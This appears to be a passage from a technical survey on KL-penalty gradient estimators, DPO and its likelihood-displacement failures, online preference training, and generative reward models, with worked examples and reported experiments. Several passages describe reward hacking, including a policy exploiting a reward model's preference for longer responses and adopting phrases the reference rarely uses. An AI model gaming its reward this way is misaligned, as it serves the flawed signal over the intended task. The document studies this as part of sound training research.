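K3's low variance also does not carry over to its gradient. In the example, K3's standard deviation is about a third of K1's, but the gradient from a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.45 with K3 in the loss and 0.26 with K1 in the reward.

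Tang and Munos point out that the restraining effect of K3 in the loss is an accident. Multiplying the added term $u-1$ by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the gradient by the same constant. With a constant of 0.5, the average estimate in the example is still 0.193, but the gradient drops from 0.300 to 0.150.

### Tokens that lead the policy astray later

A response has many tokens, and each one affects which text follows. Suppose the policy's first token differs little from what the reference would write, with a log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of 0.1, but it leads into two tokens with log-ratios of 2.0 and 1.5. The full gradient of the divergence multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward:

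$$\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s|x,y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s|x,y_{<s})}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t}).$$

The first token's weight is $0.1+2.0+1.5 = 3.6$. A loss that handles each token separately gives it a weight of 0.1, because it ignores the divergence that the token causes later. Tang and Munos call this a partial gradient. K2 in the loss has the same fault, although its gradient is correct for each token taken alone. K1 in the reward avoids it if each token is credited with the penalties that come after it, as in RLOO, which sums the penalties over the whole response into one number.

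### What the wrong gradients did in training

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a choice among 100 options, where they could compute the right answer. With K1 in the loss, the divergence grew because the updates were pure noise. With K3 in the loss, the divergence shrank, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, training with K3 also settled on a different policy from the one that maximizes the intended objective, and larger samples didn't correct this.

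The difference can be large even in a small case. Suppose A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each a probability of 0.5. The intended objective is highest when the policy writes B about once in 22,000 draws. With K3 in the loss, the trained policy still writes B about once in 21 draws.

With language models, the results depended on how far the policy moved. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with $\beta = 0.001$, and K3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and divergence as the correct gradient. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, using only the divergence. The policy started far from its target, and K3 in the loss did little to reduce the divergence. The correct gradient for each token reduced it, and the full gradient,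 which also includes later tokens, reduced it faster.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems using RLOO, with five responses per problem and four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. They also trained Qwen models asynchronously, on mathematics and the Countdown number puzzle, using samples generated several policy versions earlier.

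| Setting | On-policy training | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | stable | stable |
| K1 in the loss | often unstable | unstable |
| K3 in the reward | partial or complete collapse at every β | unstable |
| K3 in the loss | stable | stable |

K1 in the loss should behave like training with no penalty, since its average gradient is zero. But it adds noise, and the Llama runs became unstable at three of the four values of $\beta$.

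Models learned under both stable settings, but those trained with K1 in the reward did better than those trained with K3 in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, the gain for Qwen was 6 percent on mathematics tests and 19 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it hadn't trained on. For Llama, the gains were 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on the sciences. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40 to 47.6 percent counts as 19 percent. With Qwen at $\beta = 0.1$, using K1 in both the reward and the loss, or K3 in both, also beat using K3 in the loss alone.

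Some of this advantage may come from a weaker penalty rather than a more accurate one. Shah and colleagues compared the methods at equal $\beta$, not at equal distance from the reference policy. They found that raising $\beta$ lowered accuracy with both methods, and that the policies trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference by the one distance measure they reported. They say their measurements don't explain the difference in accuracy.

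The rewards in all these experiments were verifiable, which makes a weak penalty look better than it would with a preference reward. In a code-reasoning test by Shah and colleagues, training with no penalty worked best, and *Lecture 10* notes that many recipes for verifiable rewards have dropped the penalty. A learned reward model has errors that the policy can exploit, and in the preference experiments by Ono and colleagues, true quality collapsed when the penalty was very small. A bug that silently turns off the penalty, as K1 in the loss does, would probably be much more harmful with a learned reward model.

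### Why K3 in the loss usually works

The two divergences, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, are both zero when the policies are equal and have nearly the same value when the policies are close. If the policy in the two-token example gives A a probability of 0.55, the true gradient is 0.0497 and K3 in the loss gives 0.0500. Most runs with a substantial penalty keep the policy close to the reference.

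Far from the reference, K3 in the loss can give a gradient that is much too large or much too small. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.99, the true gradient is 0.045 but K3 in the loss gives 0.49, which pushes strongly to restore the token that the policy now rarely produces. If instead the reference gives A a probability of only 0.001 and the policy has raised it to 0.5, the true gradient is 1.73 but K3 in the loss gives 0.50. Reward hacking often looks like this second case, with the policy starting to use a phrase that the reference almost never produces. K3 in the loss would discourage such a phrase less than a third as strongly as intended.

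K3 in the loss can also be unstable when it is computed over a whole response. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applied the estimators this way to diffusion language models, which fill in a response in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. K1 drove the estimated divergence far below zero, K3 made training unstable, and K2 kept it smooth. K3 was probably unstable because $u$ for a whole response is a product of token ratios and can be very large. If $u$ is 21,000, K3 multiplies the log-probability gradient by about −21,000, while K2 multiplies it by about −10.

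### Penalties on old samples

K3 estimates the divergence only if the tokens come from the current policy, as PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* documentation states. GRPO often trains on tokens from an older policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO multiplies the reward part of its objective by the importance ratio, but not the KL part.

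Suppose the samples in the two-token example come from an older policy with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. K3 in the loss then gives an average gradient of 0.41, almost twice the true value of 0.222. K1 in the loss now gives an average of −0.10 instead of zero, which pushes the policy further from the older one. This may be why Shah and colleagues found K1 in the loss even less stable when they reused samples.

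Zhang and colleagues multiply K3 by the importance ratio $w = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ before differentiating. The derivative of $w$ is $w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta(w\,K3) = w\,\big(\nabla_\theta K3 + K3\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big).$$

This contains both the direct term and the sampling term. Its average in the example is 0.222, so one factor corrects for the old samples and restores the missing term. The effect on later tokens is still missing. The full method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on competition mathematics, but it also changed the clipping and updated the reference policy during training, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the corrected penalty.

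### Corrected losses

The simplest correction is to put K1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues list the settings that do this in three popular training libraries. Developers who prefer a loss can write a surrogate with the same gradient for each token:

```
log_ratio = log_prob - ref_log_prob
wrong = mean(log_ratio)                              # K1 in the loss
right = mean(stop_gradient(log_ratio) * log_prob)
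```

Putting K2 in the loss gives the same gradient as the last line. *KDRL* (2025) also derives this result and contrasts it with K3. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gets both the value and the gradient right by multiplying K3 by $\pi_\theta/\text{stop\_gradient}(\pi_\theta)$. This factor, which Foerster and colleagues used in *DiCE*, leaves the value unchanged and adds the missing sampling term to the gradient.

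Putting K1 in the reward causes a separate problem when the trainer uses GRPO. If all the responses in a group are correct, their penalized rewards differ only in the penalty. GRPO then cancels $\beta$ when it divides by the standard deviation, so the penalty has the same full-sized effect however small $\beta$ is. Shah and colleagues avoided this by using RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which skip the division.

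In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried K1 in the reward with ordinary GRPO, and training collapsed for all three of their models. Their alternative, FRPO, computes GRPO's advantages from the original rewards, then subtracts from each token's advantage $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over their six mathematics benchmarks.

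| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, penalty in the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| FRPO | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

FRPO did much better than the ordinary loss on the largest model but worse on the middle-sized one, so a more accurate gradient of the KL divergence doesn't guarantee a better model.

Zhang and Ba go further and argue against counting later tokens when responses are long and the reward is reliable. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO, which penalizes each token separately, averaged 31.2 percent, while WARP, an earlier method that penalizes the whole response, averaged 10.6 percent. Because WARP is a separate training method, the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

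Their own method replaces the fixed reference policy with a moving average of the policy's recent weights, which raised GRPO's score to 34.8 percent. It also computes the divergence exactly over the 32 most probable tokens at each position and estimates the rest from one extra sampled token. With this more precise penalty, the intended divergence scored 36.4 percent and the swapped one 42.3 percent. The intended divergence caught up only when they added a term that kept the policy's choices more varied. So the swapped divergence that GRPO minimizes by accident may suit some tasks better. However, a moving reference lets the policy drift away from the starting model, which would be riskier with a reward model that the policy can exploit.

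## Training the policy directly on preferences (DPO and related losses)

Policy-gradient methods must repeatedly sample responses from the policy and obtain a reward for each one. Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) avoids both steps by turning the KL-penalized objective into a loss on recorded comparisons, which backpropagation can differentiate like any supervised loss.

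### From the penalized objective to a loss on pairs

For one prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big].$$

Now define a distribution $\pi^*$ by multiplying each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

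Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this reward into the objective leaves $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. For example, if the reference policy generates responses A and B with probability $1/2$ each, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, and $\beta = 1$, then the best policy generates A with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$.

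Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both. It cancels, just as the arbitrary constant $c(x)$ cancels in a reward model's loss. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and used the reward model's loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$:

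$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big).$$

The policy therefore also acts as a reward model. Its implicit reward $\hat r$ for a response is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference.

### What the gradient does

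The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,(g_w - g_l),$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the preferred and the rejected response's log-probability.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. If the policy currently gives them −42 and −35, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and 0.3. The rejected response's reward is higher by 0.5, so the weight is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. If later training brings the log-probabilities to −38 and −56, the implicit rewards become 0.2 and −1.8, and the weight falls to $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. As in a reward model's loss, the weight is the probability assigned to the wrong choice, so pairs already ordered correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this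 weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

Cai (2025) points out in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that REINFORCE gives the same gradient as DPO if the preferred response gets a reward of +1, the rejected one gets −1, the baseline is zero, and the result is multiplied by DPO's weight. However, REINFORCE averages over responses from the current policy, while DPO's pairs may be months old and may come from another model.

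Because both responses are fixed, backpropagation computes DPO's gradient exactly for the pairs in the batch, as it does for a reward model. But DPO minimizes a loss on those pairs instead of maximizing the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The two goals coincide if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy matches their preference probabilities for every possible pair. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that, with a finite dataset, no theorem establishes how much a lower loss raises the expected reward.

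DPO is weakest on responses outside its dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a response that isn't in the training pairs provides no preference signal. Its probability can still change because all responses share the policy's weights and their probabilities must sum to 1.

### How the preferred response can lose probability

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so very different policies can have the same loss. The table continues the example with $\beta = 0.1$.

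| Policy | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Reward gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Preferred response rises | −38 | −56 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Both responses fall | −50 | −68 | 2 | 0.13 |

In the last row, the preferred response is about 22,000 times less likely than at the start, yet the loss has fallen as much as in the row above. The lost probability has gone to responses that nobody compared.

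Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens. A small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l \approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is the step size times $\beta$ times the weight. Raising the preferred response drags the rejected one up when the gradients overlap, and lowering the rejected one drags the preferred one down. Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the rejected one. If the inner product is 2, the preferred log-probability rises by $2C$ and the rejected one falls by $7C$, as intended. If the inner product is 5, they fall by $C$ and $4C$. With the squared lengths swapped, an inner product of 5 makes both of them rise. The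 gap widens in all three cases, since it grows by $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$.

Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often had the larger gradient, which makes the probabilities of both responses fall. Text shared by the two responses makes their gradients overlap more. They trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short statements, using pairs of responses that differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". The preferred response became more likely when it consisted of that word alone. It became less likely when identical words followed in both responses, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the differing words pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words were almost parallel.

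### When the lost probability goes to the opposite answer

The preferred answer can lose probability even when the two answers share no text. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this in models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers, and they call the effect likelihood displacement. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

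| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Among the tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |

The first case is harmless because the model's answer still expresses agreement. In the other two, training on a pair of near-synonyms made the opposite answer more likely.

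The reason lies in the vectors that represent tokens in the final layer. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the hidden vector for the text so far, and DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, for simplicity, that each token's vector is a single number, −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is $-1-(-2) = +1$, so the hidden vector moves in the positive direction. When it moves by one unit, the logit of "No" falls by one and that of "Never" by two, which widens the gap between them and lowers the loss, but the logit of "Yes" rises by one.

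Displacement also occurred in safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, had a model write two responses to each, and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. The share of these prompts that the model refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. Training on a policy's own responses therefore doesn't prevent displacement if the trainer collects them only once.

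Displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where many responses are about equally good, but it is more damaging where few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and names displacement as a likely contributor. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as on the training pairs.

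### Repairs

The most common fix adds a supervised term that directly raises the preferred response's log-probability. This increases the ratio of the weight on $g_w$ to the weight on $g_l$. In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, a ratio of 1.5 changes the preferred log-probability by $1.5\times4 - 5 = +1$ and the rejected one by $1.5\times5 - 9 = -1.5$, in units of $C$. With a ratio of 2, the changes are +3 and +1, so the rejected response becomes more likely too. Yuan and colleagues show that a ratio of $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which is 1.5 here, never moves either response's log-probability the wrong way in a small step. Computing this ratio requires the lengths of both gradients for each pair, which ordinary training doesn't provide.

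Razin and colleagues removed the troublesome pairs instead. They score a pair by

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_k h^-_k \Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2,$$

where $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the hidden vectors at each position of the preferred and rejected responses. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. When the researchers trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the groups with higher scores always lost more probability. The number of edits separating the two texts had no such relationship with displacement. In the safety experiment, keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term did, though the supervised term also prevented the drop.

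Pairs of similar responses therefore give a reward model only weak updates, but they can move a DPO policy toward unwanted responses.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) derives a new loss, SquaredPO, from a different measure of divergence. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on the TL;DR summaries, some preferred responses became less likely in the first pass through the data. Under DPO, 99.99 percent of those responses became even less likely in the second pass, compared with 10.91 percent under SquaredPO.

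Modifying DPO so that the preferred response stays likely doesn't necessarily produce a better model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that Li (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO and that none beat the original after a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Fixed pairs or fresh ones

Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO, but the current policy generates new pairs of responses during training. If the policy starts to give a bad response more probability, that response can now appear in a pair and be rejected. People can't label new pairs at every step, so a reward model or another language model labels them instead. Online DPO therefore needs sampling during training and a separate labeler, both of which DPO was designed to avoid.

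Lanchantin and colleagues made one of the clearest comparisons by varying only how often they copied the trainer's weights to the model that generates responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from real users, scored the responses with a preference reward model, and paired the best response with the worst. In a separate experiment, they trained it on mathematics, with a checker scoring the responses. In the table, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test instruction following with GPT-4o as the judge, and MATH500 gives accuracy in percent.

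| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO, new weights every step | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Moving from fixed to fresh pairs made far more difference than choosing between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval and lower on Arena-Hard. Updating the generator every 10 steps achieved most of the gain. Updating it every 100 steps worked about as well as every step in mathematics, but was too unstable on the preference task.

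Fresh pairs also seem to reduce displacement. In the mathematics runs with fresh pairs, the preferred responses did not become much less likely, and adding a supervised term did not help. Some of the gain on the preference task may be reward hacking, since the reward model scored longer responses higher and the policy exploited this by producing longer responses. The researchers limited this effect by choosing the final checkpoint with a length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for length.

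*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why fresh pairs help. The analysis uses a coverage number $C$, which is large when the starting policy rarely writes the kinds of responses that the target policy would. To get within a distance $\epsilon$ of the target, an offline method needs at least about $C/\epsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. Online DPO needs only about the larger of $C\log(R/\epsilon)$ and $R^2/\epsilon^2$, where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting policy. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, that is 100,000 pairs offline and 3,000 online. The first round of online training still has poor coverage, but it moves the policy closer to the target, so the next round's pairs are more informative. The proof assumes a simplified policy with fixed features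 and a labeler that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

In their experiment, which used a reward model as the labeler, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.0 on AlpacaEval before training and 41.3 after three passes of offline DPO. Three rounds of online DPO gave 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4. Online DPO beat the offline result only from the second round on, and those later rounds also added new labels, while the offline run reused its first set. The offline runs of Lanchantin and colleagues repeated their pairs too, so part of the measured advantage in both studies may come from having more labeled pairs rather than from using pairs written by the current policy.

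Offline DPO is still a reasonable choice when generating responses takes a lot of compute or when the labels come from people. *OffSeeker* (2026) used it to train agents for long research tasks, with about 21,000 pairs prepared in advance. Offline pairs can contain human judgments, which an online method has to replace with a model's predictions. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that online training is more prone to losing variety, because a policy that writes less varied responses then trains on less varied data.

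Policy gradients can use the size of a reward and every response in a group, whereas DPO uses only the order of one pair, so scores of 3 and 1 have the same effect as 1.1 and 1. This mattered less than one might expect in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, where averaging DPO's loss over every pairing of a correct with an incorrect answer made no substantial difference. However, they tested only one 8-billion-parameter starting model, and their DPO runs often diverged suddenly until they adjusted the optimizer.

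### Regressing the log-ratio on a reward

A trainer who already has a reward model can keep DPO's log-ratios and also use the size of the reward. REBEL (2024) has the latest policy, $\mu$, write two responses and minimizes the squared error

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\mu(y_1|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}{\mu(y_2|x)} - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

If the rewards differ by 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios should differ by 5. Every pair therefore has a finite target, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap for a pair whose labels all agree. At the first update the log-ratios are zero, and the gradient of this loss is

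$$-2\beta\,\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\,(g_1-g_2),$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the log-probability gradients. A descent step on it moves the weights in exactly the direction of RLOO with two responses. The methods diverge only in later updates, when REBEL's step shrinks as the log-ratios approach their target. REBEL can also displace probability, because its loss depends only on a difference of log-probabilities.

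Kim and colleagues also point out that REBEL's penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves over repeated rounds. Each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $K$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and approaches 1. In their experiment, REBEL's AlpacaEval score rose to 43.8 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward already incorporated in earlier rounds was still improving in the fifth round, though its score was only slightly higher, at 44.1.

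SPPO (self-play preference optimization, 2024) replaces the reward with a win rate, the probability that a response beats another one from the same policy. Win rates can represent cyclic preferences, which no single score can. SPPO fits each response separately:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} \approx \text{win rate}(y) - \tfrac12.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a response with a win rate of 0.7 should become $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely, and one with a win rate of 0.3 should become 7.4 times less likely. Each response has its own target, so the loss penalizes the preferred response's probability for falling below its target even if the gap between the two responses widens. On the TL;DR data, Yuan and colleagues found that SPPO raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones.

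The ½ is an approximation. The exact optimum satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} = f(x,y) - c(x),$$

where $f$ is the reward or win rate and $c(x)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the normalizing constant. Suppose a policy writes A and B half the time each, and A always beats B. If ties count as half a win, the win rates are 0.75 and 0.25. With $\beta = 0.1$, SPPO's target for A is $0.5 \times e^{2.5} \approx 6.1$, which is impossible for a probability. The exact constant is 0.68, and it gives A a probability of 0.993. REBEL avoids the constant by subtracting one response from another, but then it needs two responses per prompt.

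### KLPO and stale samples

In an asynchronous system, long tasks make waiting for a second response inefficient, and the sampler's weights are usually out of date. Zhang designed KL-regularized policy optimization (KLPO, October 2026) for this setting. It fits the same equation, but token by token, with the stale sampler as $\mu$ and the token's advantage under the sampler as $f$. Advantages average to zero under the sampler, so the best-fitting constant is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the sampler's next-token distribution to the trainer's. The system can compute this at each position without a second response.

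The advantages would normally require a critic, but Zhang proves that the final reward $R$ can stand in for them. The gradient of the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t \big(R - \beta\,\ell_t\big)\big(s_t - \mathbb{E}_\mu[s_t]\big)\Big], \qquad \ell_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t|x,y_{<t})},$$

where $s_t$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability under the trainer, and the inner average runs over the tokens the sampler could have written at that position. This is score centering with $R - \beta\ell_t$ in place of $R$, so the push on a token weakens as its probability rises.

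Suppose a token's probability has grown from 0.01 under the sampler to 0.06 under the trainer. An importance-weighted update multiplies the token's gradient by 6, or by less if the trainer clips the ratio, which adds bias. KLPO uses only the logarithm of the ratio, $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the coefficient is $1 - 0.1 \times 1.79 \approx 0.82$. Leaving out the ratio doesn't change the target, because the equation holds separately for every token. In the same way, any two points on a line determine the same line.

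Zhang proves that the loss has a unique minimum at the intended target if the model can represent that target. One response per prompt then gives an unbiased gradient estimate, even when tools return random results. The proof also requires complete, unfiltered responses from a sampler whose probabilities the system recorded. Beam's training run would not have met this condition, because Reflection discarded responses that missed a deadline. If the model can't represent the target, the regression and the original objective can have different optima. If the data come from several versions of the sampler, each version has a different target, and the trained policy is a compromise between them.

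The centering also has to be exact, which requires either the sampler's full next-token distribution or extra tokens sampled from it. Storing only the most probable tokens takes less memory than storing the full distribution, but it brings back some bias. With exact centering, adding a constant to a preference model's scores doesn't change the average gradient. The constant still adds noise when there is only one response per prompt, because there is no group mean to cancel it.

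These results concern the gradient and the location of the optimum. Zhang leaves convergence, the number of samples needed and large-scale experiments to future work, so it is still an open question whether KLPO trains a language model better than clipped importance ratios do.

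## Reward models that write out their judgment

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, then writes which response is better. Reflection used one to train Beam on open-ended conversations. A generative reward model can use what it learned in pretraining and reason before it decides. But if it samples its reasoning, training it poses the same gradient problem as training the policy, because backpropagation can't pass through sampled text.

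An answer-only judge avoids the problem by outputting only the letter A or B, whereas a reasoning judge writes an argument before giving its verdict.

### Exact and estimated gradients

Let $c$ stand for the prompt and both responses, and $v^*$ for the letter of the preferred response. An answer-only judge with weights $\phi$ minimizes the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\log \pi_\phi(v^*|c).$$

Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, as it does for a Bradley–Terry reward model. The judge takes both responses as input and doesn't score them separately, so it can represent cyclic preferences. Its verdict can also depend on which response comes first, so trainers usually show it every pair in both orders.

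A reasoning judge samples an argument $z$ before the verdict. The probability of the right verdict is therefore a sum over all possible arguments:

$$p = \sum_z \pi_\phi(z|c)\,\pi_\phi(v^*|c,z).$$

Nobody can compute this sum. The usual solution is to give a sample a reward $R$ of 1 if its verdict $v$ matches the label and 0 otherwise. The average reward is exactly $p$, and the score-function estimator gives its gradient:

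$$\nabla_\phi\, p = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\big(\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(z|c) + \nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(v|c,z)\big)\big].$$

Suppose the judge writes a sound argument 30 percent of the time and then picks the right response with probability 0.9. Otherwise it writes a poor argument and picks the right response with probability 0.4. Its overall accuracy is $0.3\times0.9 + 0.7\times0.4 = 0.55$, and about half of its right verdicts follow a poor argument. A single sample therefore often reinforces a poor argument, though training still favors the sound argument on average, because its expected reward is 0.35 above the mean and the poor argument's is 0.15 below it.

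The two objectives also weight pairs differently, because cross-entropy maximizes $\log p$ and the right-or-wrong reward maximizes $p$. If $\Delta$ is the log-odds of the right verdict, both gradients are multiples of $\nabla_\phi\Delta$, and the table gives the multiplier for each.

| Probability of the right verdict | Cross-entropy, $1-p$ | Right-or-wrong reward, $p(1-p)$ | GRPO, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
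|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Cross-entropy puts more weight on the pairs that the judge gets wrong. The right-or-wrong reward gives a badly misjudged pair no more weight than one the judge has nearly mastered. Training with this reward therefore corrects mistakes more slowly, but is probably also less sensitive to wrong labels.

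Cross-entropy and the right-or-wrong reward have different optima when people disagree. If 70 percent of people prefer A, cross-entropy is lowest when the judge gives A a probability of 0.7, as is the Bradley–Terry loss. The average right-or-wrong reward is $0.7p_A + 0.3(1-p_A)$, where $p_A$ is the probability that the judge picks A, and it is highest at $p_A = 1$. A judge trained on this reward learns to pick the majority choice every time, so its verdicts no longer reflect how divided people are.

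Sampling adds little if the judge states its verdict before explaining it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies models that label programs as buggy or correct, shows that the verdict gradients of all samples for one program lie along a single line. The group's rewards determine only which way to move along that line and how far. Cross-entropy on the verdict gives the same direction without sampling.

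### Recovering the logarithm

A reasoning judge can also be trained to maximize $\log p$. The gradient is $\nabla_\phi\, p$ divided by $p$, which equals the average of $\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(z,v^*|c)$ over only those arguments that lead to the right verdict. Following this gradient trains the judge to imitate its own successful arguments.

Early methods did roughly this. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) used STaR, which samples arguments, keeps those that end in the right verdict, and fine-tunes the judge on them. On the UltraFeedback preference data, accuracy fell from 67.4 to 66.1 percent over three rounds. With DPO in place of the imitation step, which let training also use the failed arguments, accuracy rose from 69.3 to 72.1 percent. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained the judge on written arguments and approximated the sum over arguments only at inference, by averaging the judge's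 verdict probability over 32 sampled arguments.

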